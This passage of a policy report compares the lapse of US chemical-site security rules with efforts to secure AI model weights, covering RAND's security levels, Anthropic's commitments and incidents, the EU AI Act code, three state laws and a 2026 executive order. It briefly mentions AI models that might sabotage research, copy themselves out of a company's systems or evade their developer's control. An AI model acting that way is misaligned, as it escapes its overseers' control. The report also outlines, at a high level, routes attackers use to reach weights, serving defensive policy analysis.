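Paul's point about new companies is harder to dismiss. Supporters of the program noted that the chemical industry wanted it renewed, and the American Coatings Association's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Update* did call for renewal, although most of its regulated members' sites were in tier 4. But established companies had already paid for their fences and alarms, so they had less to fear from the rules than newcomers did. The association instead argued that without a national program, companies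 might face a patchwork of state and local rules. That reason is believable and compatible with Paul's argument.

### What stopped

When the program lapsed in 2023, CISA lost the power to make sites report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their security plans, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Companies could choose to keep their fences and guards, but the government no longer had up-to-date information on where the chemicals were. Murray estimated that in the first four months after the lapse, at least 200 sites acquired chemicals in quantities that needed better protection.

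Companies could not replace CISA's vetting of their staff, because only the government can check names against the terrorist watchlist. CISA had begun it in 2015 at the highest-risk sites and extended it to the rest in 2019. The agency vetted about 500,000 people, at a cost of about $500,000 a year, and found 13 on the watchlist.

Murray wrote that CISA would likely have found another watchlist match in the four months after the lapse, when it would have received about 36,000 names. At the earlier rate of 13 in 500,000, that many names would produce 0.94 matches on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 60 percent, which only just justifies "likely." A match also does not prove that someone was planning an attack. Even so, the vetting was cheap, and companies and CISA officials told the GAO that its loss was the most serious consequence of the lapse.

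### Voluntary help, and then less of it

CISA still had ChemLock, a free program started in 2021 that offered site assessments, training and exercises to any company that asked. The roughly 100 CFATS inspectors moved to ChemLock, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. Murray called the program "in no way a replacement". A voluntary program reaches companies that already care about security and cannot make them fix the problems an assessor finds.

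The government then cut ChemLock, the voluntary program, too. The number of active CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. CISA stopped doing most ChemLock site assessments and stopped sending former inspectors to support individual sites. Companies told the GAO that they had lost contacts who knew their sites well and with whom they could discuss weaknesses without fear of punishment. The GAO spoke to only six companies and three trade associations, but the staffing figures support their account.

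In its September 2026 audit, the GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have staff vetted voluntarily, and ask Congress for authority if needed. DHS refused, citing legal and privacy problems and the resources required. It argued that its existing help, including ChemLock, was sufficient. That argument is hard to accept because CISA's own officials had told the auditors that the lack of vetting posed significant risks.

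At the time of the audit, Congress had not restored the program. CISA had not assessed how the lapse had affected security at chemical sites, so nobody knows whether theft has become more common. The CFATS rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, including deadlines and fines that CISA had no power to enforce.

### Temporary authority

An end date is supposed to make lawmakers review a program before they renew it, which is appealing for AI because a rule may be out of date within a year or two. But in 2023 the approaching end date led lawmakers who wanted to improve CFATS to put off their changes to protect its renewal, and the program lapsed anyway.

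It also made planning harder. Representative August Pfluger of Texas complained in the House debate that companies were investing millions of dollars without knowing what the long-term rules would be. When companies and the regulator's experts expect a requirement to end, the companies may delay spending on it and the experts may look for other jobs.

Security laws outside the chemical sector can lapse too. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a federal law protecting companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats is now in force only until December 11, 2026, under a stopgap measure. Banks and utilities want Congress to extend it through 2035.

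Congress could give an AI security regulator permanent authority and still require a review every few years. The House's 2014 CFATS bill came close, granting permanent authority but authorizing only three years of funding. If lawmakers insisted on an end date, they could keep approved plans binding and inspections running until Congress voted to end them. One senator's objection would then delay improvements to the program instead of shutting it down.

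## RAND's five security levels for model weights, and where the developers stand

The US chemical program sorted sites into tiers by how much harm an attack could do. A widely used scale for AI instead ranks a developer's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5 and comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including 14 senior staff at frontier developers and 6 government specialists in information security. RAND noted that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irretrievably.

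### Five classes of attacker

RAND began with the attackers, whom it sorted into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5:

| Class | Kind of operation | Examples | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups that are not trying very hard | SL2 |
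| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that matter most to the most powerful states | SL5 |

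The classes combine money, skill, staff, equipment and existing access into a single ranking, and attackers in each class can do everything those in lower classes can. RAND admits this is a crude simplification. A disgruntled engineer and a criminal gang are both in OC3, although the engineer already has a login and the gang has better hacking tools. RAND grouped them because stopping either takes a similar investment, so SL3 includes measures against both.

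An intelligence service can operate at OC4 or OC5, depending on how badly it wants the weights. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year (American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011), but they attempt only a handful at OC5. A developer may therefore need better security as its models become more important, even if it faces the same attackers.

RAND is also less confident about the top of the scale. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the attackers its level is meant to stop, but for SL5 a developer needs only a plausible claim that the system would stop most attackers at that level.

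### How RAND estimated what attackers can do

RAND listed 38 ways an attacker could reach model weights, grouped into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorized code, misusing login credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing it. The other five cover physical entry, attacks through suppliers, recruiting or coercing people, eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, and attacks specific to AI. The last category includes distillation, which copies part of a model's ability without taking the weights.

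Attackers have used most of the routes. RAND included a route if it found evidence of such use, if most experts who commented thought the route likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were still secret.

Good security in one category does not make up for a gap in another. An excellent firewall, for example, won't stop a bribed engineer. A developer may also keep copies of the weights in several places for training, research, internal use and serving customers. A thief will look for the least protected copy, much as a thief at a nuclear site looks for the least protected route.

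The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate. Most experts commented on a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. The published scores roughly summarize the experts' opinions and are not true averages.

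Each score is an estimate of how likely a route is to bring a thief closer to the weights, not to obtain them, in a single operation against an ordinary technology company with basic security. A high score therefore doesn't mean a well-defended developer will probably lose its weights. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent.

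RAND then used the scores to help sort security measures. It assigned a measure that defends against a particular route to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route. Eight routes were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a developer that prepares only for criminals and its own staff could overlook them.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about physical entry, suppliers, human spies and the abilities of states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scores for OC4 and OC5 are therefore best read as informed guesses. RAND suspected these scores were too low, because most state operations never become public and states can reuse tools they have already paid for.

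The scores for weaker attackers may also have become too low, because they date from before AI models were good at hacking. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting program. RAND's SL2 calls for such a program. But if three people with a commercial AI model can break into a frontier developer, attackers in the lower classes are probably more dangerous than they were in 2024.

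### From SL3 to SL5

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND gives long lists, from which these are some of the main additions:

| Subject | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Central storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |
| Access | Only through software that makes copying harder, with approval from more than one person | Specialized hardware for every outside connection | Supervision of everyone who enters |
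| Staff | A program to detect insider threats | A stronger program, with occasional tests of employees' integrity | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |
| Suppliers | Security that matches the developer's own | Audits of the code in all hardware | Software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| Testing | Mock attacks by an elite outside team, including insider scenarios | Repeated attempts to exfiltrate the weights | An active search for unknown software flaws |
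| Independent layers of security | Two | Four | Eight |

SL3 mainly reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. The developer can give employees software that lets them run or retrain a model without copying the weights. SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

At SL4 the developer builds its most important defenses into hardware rather than software, because a state may know of software flaws that the makers have not found. If a device let only one megabyte a second leave the storage system, a thief would need about 23 days to send out a two-terabyte file. Like a thick vault door, this delay helps only if someone notices the thief in time. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would greatly improve security while barely hindering legitimate users, and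 others thought they would improve security less and hinder users more.

The number of independent layers doubles at each step because RAND expects stronger attackers to get through more of them. An attacker with even odds of defeating any one layer would get through two layers 25 percent of the time, four about 6 percent, and eight about 0.4 percent. These odds hold only if the layers fail independently. If one administrator can switch off all eight, a thief only has to recruit that administrator.

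The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless a developer cut the number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They agreed much more about confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data during processing. RAND thought this technology could greatly improve security soon, though it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

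RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Even SL4 would make research slower and less convenient.

### A draft standard for SL5

A nonprofit group, the SL5 Task Force, has been trying since March 2025 to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The group reports in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that more than 50 people are taking part, including decision-makers at AI companies, data center operators, chip suppliers and national security officials. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, calls for a national effort with the same goal.

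*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), presents the group's first draft, released in spring 2026. The draft builds on a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The June edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), has 43 controls in 10 families. They concentrate on buildings, hardware and staff, because a developer has to plan for these years in advance. A company can update its software in a week, but it can't quickly rebuild a data center that lacks the necessary isolation.

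The draft covers more than RAND's scale does. Besides weights, it aims to protect research, the inputs an attacker could use to corrupt a model, and the outputs a rival could use for distillation. It also treats an AI model as a kind of insider if it tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems.

The SL5 Task Force's *threat model* leaves each developer to decide which of its models are capable enough to need SL5. A voluntary standard can hardly do otherwise, but a regulator that adopted the draft would have to set the thresholds itself. The Department of Homeland Security did this in the chemical program, because a company could save a lot of money by classing its own stock as harmless.

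### Guarding ideas as well as files

A developer can keep its weights safe and still lose the knowledge used to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

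A stolen insight, unlike stolen weights, is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to train a model, but that thief can use it again in every later model. For example, a rival that learned how to improve a model by training it on people's preferences between its answers, before anyone published the method, could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the 2024 method. They consulted 20 experts, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and identified 44 routes attackers could use. The experts judged human spying and careless talk to be highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Workshop participants pointed out that even the idea behind the transformer, the design used in modern language models, could have leaked in a casual conversation.

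The study sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, in addition to its levels for weights. A developer might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights. The main way to protect insights is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. Most developers could reach the lower levels with ordinary good practice. At ISL4 and ISL5, researchers might have to work in shielded rooms, pass government-style vetting and accept limits on their travel.

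Any law that protects only weights has a serious problem, because a spy who cannot steal the weights may target the researchers instead. Measures that keep researchers quiet also make it harder for them to work together. RAND takes no position on which insights a developer should keep secret, which is sensible because sharing some of them helps science and medicine.

### What Anthropic has promised

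In 2024 RAND found that developers' voluntary frameworks did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures, and offered its five security levels as a rough blueprint.

ASL-3, on Anthropic's own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but a developer could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND would probably put an employee working for a major intelligence service above OC3 anyway, but SL3 should stop insiders who act alone, and some of those are sophisticated.

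The current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. It provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports. In the roadmap, Anthropic sets a goal of preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. That goal is broader than RAND's concern with theft and copying.

*Responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's policy, says the company may not be able to reach the policy's higher levels alone. The summary cites RAND as finding that robust protection against states is "currently not possible", but RAND wrote that about SL5. RAND described SL4, which should stop most standard state operations, as costly but did not call it impossible. A developer can therefore cite RAND to explain why it has not reached SL5, but not to justify stopping at SL3.

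In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor any other frontier developer had good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that the company described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws.

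The same report disclosed that a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labeling suppliers had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model over the internet. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The flaw stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April, and the company then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

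Nobody took any weights, so the incident doesn't show how well Anthropic protects them, but it is relevant to SL3's requirement that suppliers be as secure as the developer. It also took an outsider to notice the problem, which is worrying for a company that would need to detect far more careful intruders.

### The assessments reported in December 2026

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on December 4, 2026 that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Faisal.

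The result is not very surprising, since a commentator's newsletter, attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, had already placed frontier developers broadly at SL3. But the difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 is important. Press coverage said the companies could keep out criminals and had to worry mainly about states, which is true of a company that has reached SL3. RAND's scale gives no assurance that a company below SL3 can stop a well-organized criminal group or a dishonest employee either.

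Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This objection is fair, because outsiders may miss defenses that a company keeps secret. They may also miss faults, so the true level could be higher or lower. Reuters could not independently verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

Anthropic's August report still supports the main claim, because the company had already conceded that it could not reliably stop the most capable states. The public evidence about OpenAI is weaker and rests largely on the unnamed sources and Rosen's judgment.

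Theft of a leading model could also do more damage now than when RAND published its scale. On December 2 the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A foreign state might be able to repeat those discoveries if it stole the models behind them.

Both companies appear to be trying to improve. AI developers have begun hiring from US intelligence agencies, and OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). RAND's SL4 calls for a security team with experience of state-backed attackers. However, adding restrictions is harder than adding staff. Rosen said the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and limit employees' access, all of which could slow model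 development (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the developers could do much more and that someone should require them to. Rosen wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the developers. The two proposals complement each other because a company can hardly defend itself against methods that only the government knows about.

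### A scale without a regulator

RAND's report describes its levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and leaves it to others to decide which models need which level. The NRC has adopted its design-basis threat as a binding description of the threat, but no authority has done the same with RAND's scale. A developer therefore does not break any rule merely by falling short of SL3.

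An inspector would also need more precise definitions to use the scale. "SL3" can mean that a system would probably stop OC3 attackers, or that the developer has implemented RAND's list of SL3 measures. RAND offers the list only as an estimate of the minimum, so a regulator would have to choose between enforcing the list as a prescriptive rule and treating the level as a performance standard.

Whichever it chose, it would need access to the developer's systems. Nobody is currently required to verify the security level that a developer claims or that someone else assigns to it. When a reactor's owner disagrees with the NRC about the plant's defenses, inspectors can go inside and watch a mock attack. Anthropic and RAND disagree about an assessment that RAND made from outside, and no inspector is responsible for resolving it.

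## Weight-protection duties in the EU, three US states and Washington

RAND's security levels are voluntary, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring some developers to protect their weights. The US government has asked developers to cooperate voluntarily. The laws differ mainly in who decides how much protection is enough. In the EU, a regulator can find that a developer's security is inadequate. In the three states, a developer chooses its own security practices, publishes a description of them and must then follow them.

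### "Adequate" protection in the EU

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The thresholds in the state laws are ten times higher. A company outside Europe has the same duty if it offers such a model in the EU. The duty began on August 2, 2025, but providers of models on the EU market before then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

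The article does not define "adequate" or mention theft. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, covers theft, accidental leaks and unauthorized releases. It suggests securing algorithms, servers and data sets as well as weights. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties themselves.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign have to show it by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers weights.

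### The security goal

Under that chapter, a company must write a "security goal" that names the attackers its defenses are meant to stop, including "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The company must also consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

The security goal serves the same purpose as the NRC's design-basis threat, but the company writes it. A March 2025 draft of the code would have required at least RAND's SL3, but the final version dropped that minimum.

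The goal does not have to name foreign governments. They could still count as "other expected threat actors", and a frontier developer would find it hard to argue that it does not expect foreign spies to target it. The code also does not specify how capable an insider the company must be able to stop. Anthropic, for example, puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of its current safeguards. A company could name insiders in its goal, plan only for careless or unskilled ones, and claim to have followed the code's wording. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, would have to decide whether that was adequate.

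The company then has to meet its goal with security measures in five areas:

| Area | Main objectives | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders out of the network and reduce the risk from phishing, malware and software flaws | Strong login checks, prompt software updates |
| Unreleased weights | Know where every copy is, and protect copies in storage, in transit and in use | A register of copies, encryption, confidential computing |
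| Access through software | Limit which people and programs can reach the weights, and how much data they can take out | Explicit authorization, limits on output |
| Insiders | Protect the weights from staff, and from AI models that might copy themselves out | Background checks, isolated environments for models |
| Assurance | Find out whether the defenses work | Outside security reviews, mock attacks, monitoring |

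A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For instance, a company that could not use confidential computing on its chips might isolate the machines that hold the decrypted weights and strictly limit who can reach them. Chemical sites had similar freedom under CFATS, but they submitted their plans for approval. An AI developer can adopt a substitute without asking the AI Office first.

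The code does not require a company to protect weights it has published. It also exempts a model less capable than at least one open-weight model, because a thief could download the better model for free. This exemption makes sense, but capability is hard to rank. A company's model might be worse than an open one at writing software but better at chemistry, and the company would save money by choosing the comparison that exempts it.

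### What the AI Office can do

A signatory sends the AI Office its safety and security framework, and a report on each covered model, generally by the time it puts the model on the market. The report describes the security goal and the measures meant to meet it. The public may get only a summary. The AI Office does not have to approve either document before the company can sell the model.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to assist. It can require a provider to fix a problem, restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

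The Commission's power to inspect is weaker than its power to fine. Article 92 lets it request access to a model through the model's software interface or other technical means, including source code. Such access is much more useful for checking whether the model would help someone make a weapon than for finding out whether an engineer could steal the weights, which depends on the company's networks, buildings and staff. Article 92 does not mention visits to offices or data centers, or mock attacks. An official could ask for the results of the company's own tests but would then be judging security mostly from documents.

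### The clause that three states share

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

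All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The duty to protect weights falls only on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A small company that trained an equally powerful model would not have this duty, even though its weights would be just as dangerous if stolen and probably easier to steal.

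A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including how the developer will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". California and New York use the same clause (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025; New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

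The clause applies to both insiders and outsiders but does not specify how skilled or well funded they are, so a framework written to stop amateurs and one written to stop a foreign intelligence service would both address it. "Unreleased" is also slightly ambiguous. The most natural reading includes a model that customers already use over the internet, because the developer has released access to the model but not the weights. A developer that read the clause as covering only models still in development would leave out its most widely used weights.

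The three laws differ in other ways:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each subject | How the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
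| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The words "in detail" in New York's law could matter because they give the state grounds to object to a single vague paragraph on security. The amended law also gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department has relevant experience, having regulated cybersecurity at banks and insurers since 2017. It might use its rulemaking power to specify what a description of weight security must contain.

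### Keeping one's own promises

In each state, a developer must write, publish, implement and comply with its framework. If the framework requires two people to approve every copy of the weights and one engineer makes a copy alone, the developer has broken the law even if nobody steals anything. Developers previously made this kind of promise voluntarily, and the state laws make it legally binding.

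Suppose a second developer promises only "appropriate access controls". The attorney general would struggle to prove that it had broken that promise. Precise commitments therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones, so a company's lawyers have a reason to remove the details that would make the framework useful.

A developer can also lower its standard. New York and Illinois require it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but no official has to approve the justification. The public would at least learn of a change like Anthropic's in May 2025, which narrowed the range of insiders covered by its ASL-3 security standard.

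Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their frameworks. This rule may do more for the security of weights than the clause on cybersecurity practices. A company could be fined for advertising protection against organized criminals when its own staff knew the defenses did not work. But the New York and Illinois laws excuse good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, and none of the three laws penalizes a company for admitting that its security is weak.

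Lawmakers have good reasons to start by requiring transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this approach because AI develops too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. Ziosi and colleagues expect this to produce information that lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

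The weak part of these rules is checking that developers guard against theft. California's law does not give any official a right to inspect a developer's security. An attorney general can demand documents in an investigation, and the laws in California and Illinois protect certain employees who report violations. These methods work best after something has gone wrong or someone has complained. Chemical-site inspectors, by contrast, did not have to wait for a complaint, and they found security gaps in more than a third of their visits.

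The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge the limits of transparency, stating that collective safety will also depend in part on whether developers take "due care". The law requires developers to explain the care they take but lets them decide how much to take.

### Who reads the details

Publishing a full security plan would help a thief, so the states let developers remove passages from the public framework to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets. The New York and Illinois laws require the developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the complete version for five years.

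The NRC handles the same problem by keeping plans secret from the public while its own staff read them in full. New York does not require the developer to send the complete framework to the state, so perhaps nobody outside the company will ever read the part about protecting the weights.

Illinois partly fills this gap. Starting in 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and can ban copying or note-taking.

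The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Both can ask to see the report itself, but the law lets the developer redact that too.

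Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first state to require such audits. New York considered them, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law left them out.

The audits have two limitations as a safeguard against theft. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but the law does not require expertise in stopping spies or hackers. The auditor also measures the developer against the developer's own framework, so if the framework sets a weak security standard and the developer meets it, the auditor can report compliance. The auditor could still point out the weakness, since the report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, but the law does not require the developer to raise its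 standard in response.

The Illinois law involves a suitable agency, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which also regulates radioactive materials in the state and so has staff who know how licensing and inspection work. Developers will each pay a proportionate share of the program's costs. But under the law the agency mainly receives documents and has no power to approve a framework or send inspectors.

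Illinois will also let a developer comply through a federal law or guidance document instead, if the agency judges it at least as strict on reporting incidents and comparable on reducing risk. The federal rules would have to require outside audits as well, so rules without them could not replace the Illinois ones unless Congress overrode state law.

### When a developer must report a theft

The three states' laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which includes unauthorized access to weights, or their exfiltration, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign government stole a model's weights and secretly used them for research, the theft would probably hurt nobody, at least at first, so the developer could have no duty to report it to any of the three states.

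A developer must also report harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materializes, meaning an incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition includes risks from how a developer stores a model, but only if the model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. If criminals stole a model and directed it step by step through a $2 billion cyberattack, the developer could argue that no reportable incident had occurred because humans had supervised the model throughout.

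Once an incident qualifies, a California developer has 15 days to report it, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that the incident has happened. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For a theft, the deadlines start only after someone has been hurt and the developer has reason to connect the injury to its stolen weights. That could take months or years, and a developer may never learn what happened to a stolen copy.

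New York's original rule was broader. According to the National Law Review, the RAISE Act as first signed covered the theft, accidental release or "escape" of model weights if the event provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody died or was injured. The March amendments replaced this test with California's. Governor Kathy Hochul had said that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Developers now have more uniform rules to follow, but the state gave up its best chance of learning about a theft in time to act.

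The EU's code is better on this point because it requires a report even if nobody has been injured. A signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and the code expressly includes exfiltration of weights.

Nuclear companies have much less time. Title 10, Part 74 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an NRC licensee to report a theft of plutonium or enriched uranium within one hour of discovering it. Police may be able to recover a stolen container if they hear about it quickly. Reporting stolen weights quickly could also help, since the government might find a server holding the copy or warn other developers about the thief's methods. It makes no sense in either case to wait for proof of injury before reporting.

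### Executive Order 14409

The federal government has no comparable law. Members of Congress have proposed bills, but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Trump opposes new federal AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Washington has so far relied on presidential orders, export controls and promises from companies.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its statement of policy includes protecting American "intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but no later section requires developers to guard their weights.

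Section 3, the most relevant part, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. This access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" requirements. The requirements protect the model while the government is using it, but they don't cover the copies the developer keeps.

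The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of what they can do in cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers act as independent assessors. The NRC also keeps part of its threat description secret, but it publishes the general types of attacker and weapon. The executive order, by contrast, reveals almost nothing about where the threshold lies.

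Agencies were due to finish the framework around August 1, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the government still had not published it on October 13. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, while the order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company may feel unable to refuse a request from agencies that buy its products and regulate its exports. The early access is meant for assessing the model and preparing defenses against it, so an NSA specialist who spends 30 days testing a model's hacking ability may learn nothing about the physical security of the building where its weights are stored.

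Section 4 of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This would cover a gang that used an AI model to hack a developer and copy its weights. An employee who copied the weights onto a drive without using AI might also commit a crime, but the order would not make that case a priority.

### The export-license letter

A June 2026 letter on export licenses for Anthropic's models involved another federal power, export control. Export controls restrict what a company may send abroad and, in many cases, what technology it may share with foreign citizens at home. They can prevent a developer from deliberately giving its weights to a foreign customer. But a thief would ignore a license requirement, and the requirement alone does not specify how a developer should guard weights it does not plan to export.

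The Commerce Department can attach conditions to the licenses it grants. It could allow a developer to place weights in a foreign data center only if the site met security requirements, much as the nuclear convention allows exports only with assurances of protection. That might give the government binding security rules for those copies without a new act of Congress, though copies kept in the United States would still need separate rules.

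### The White House accord

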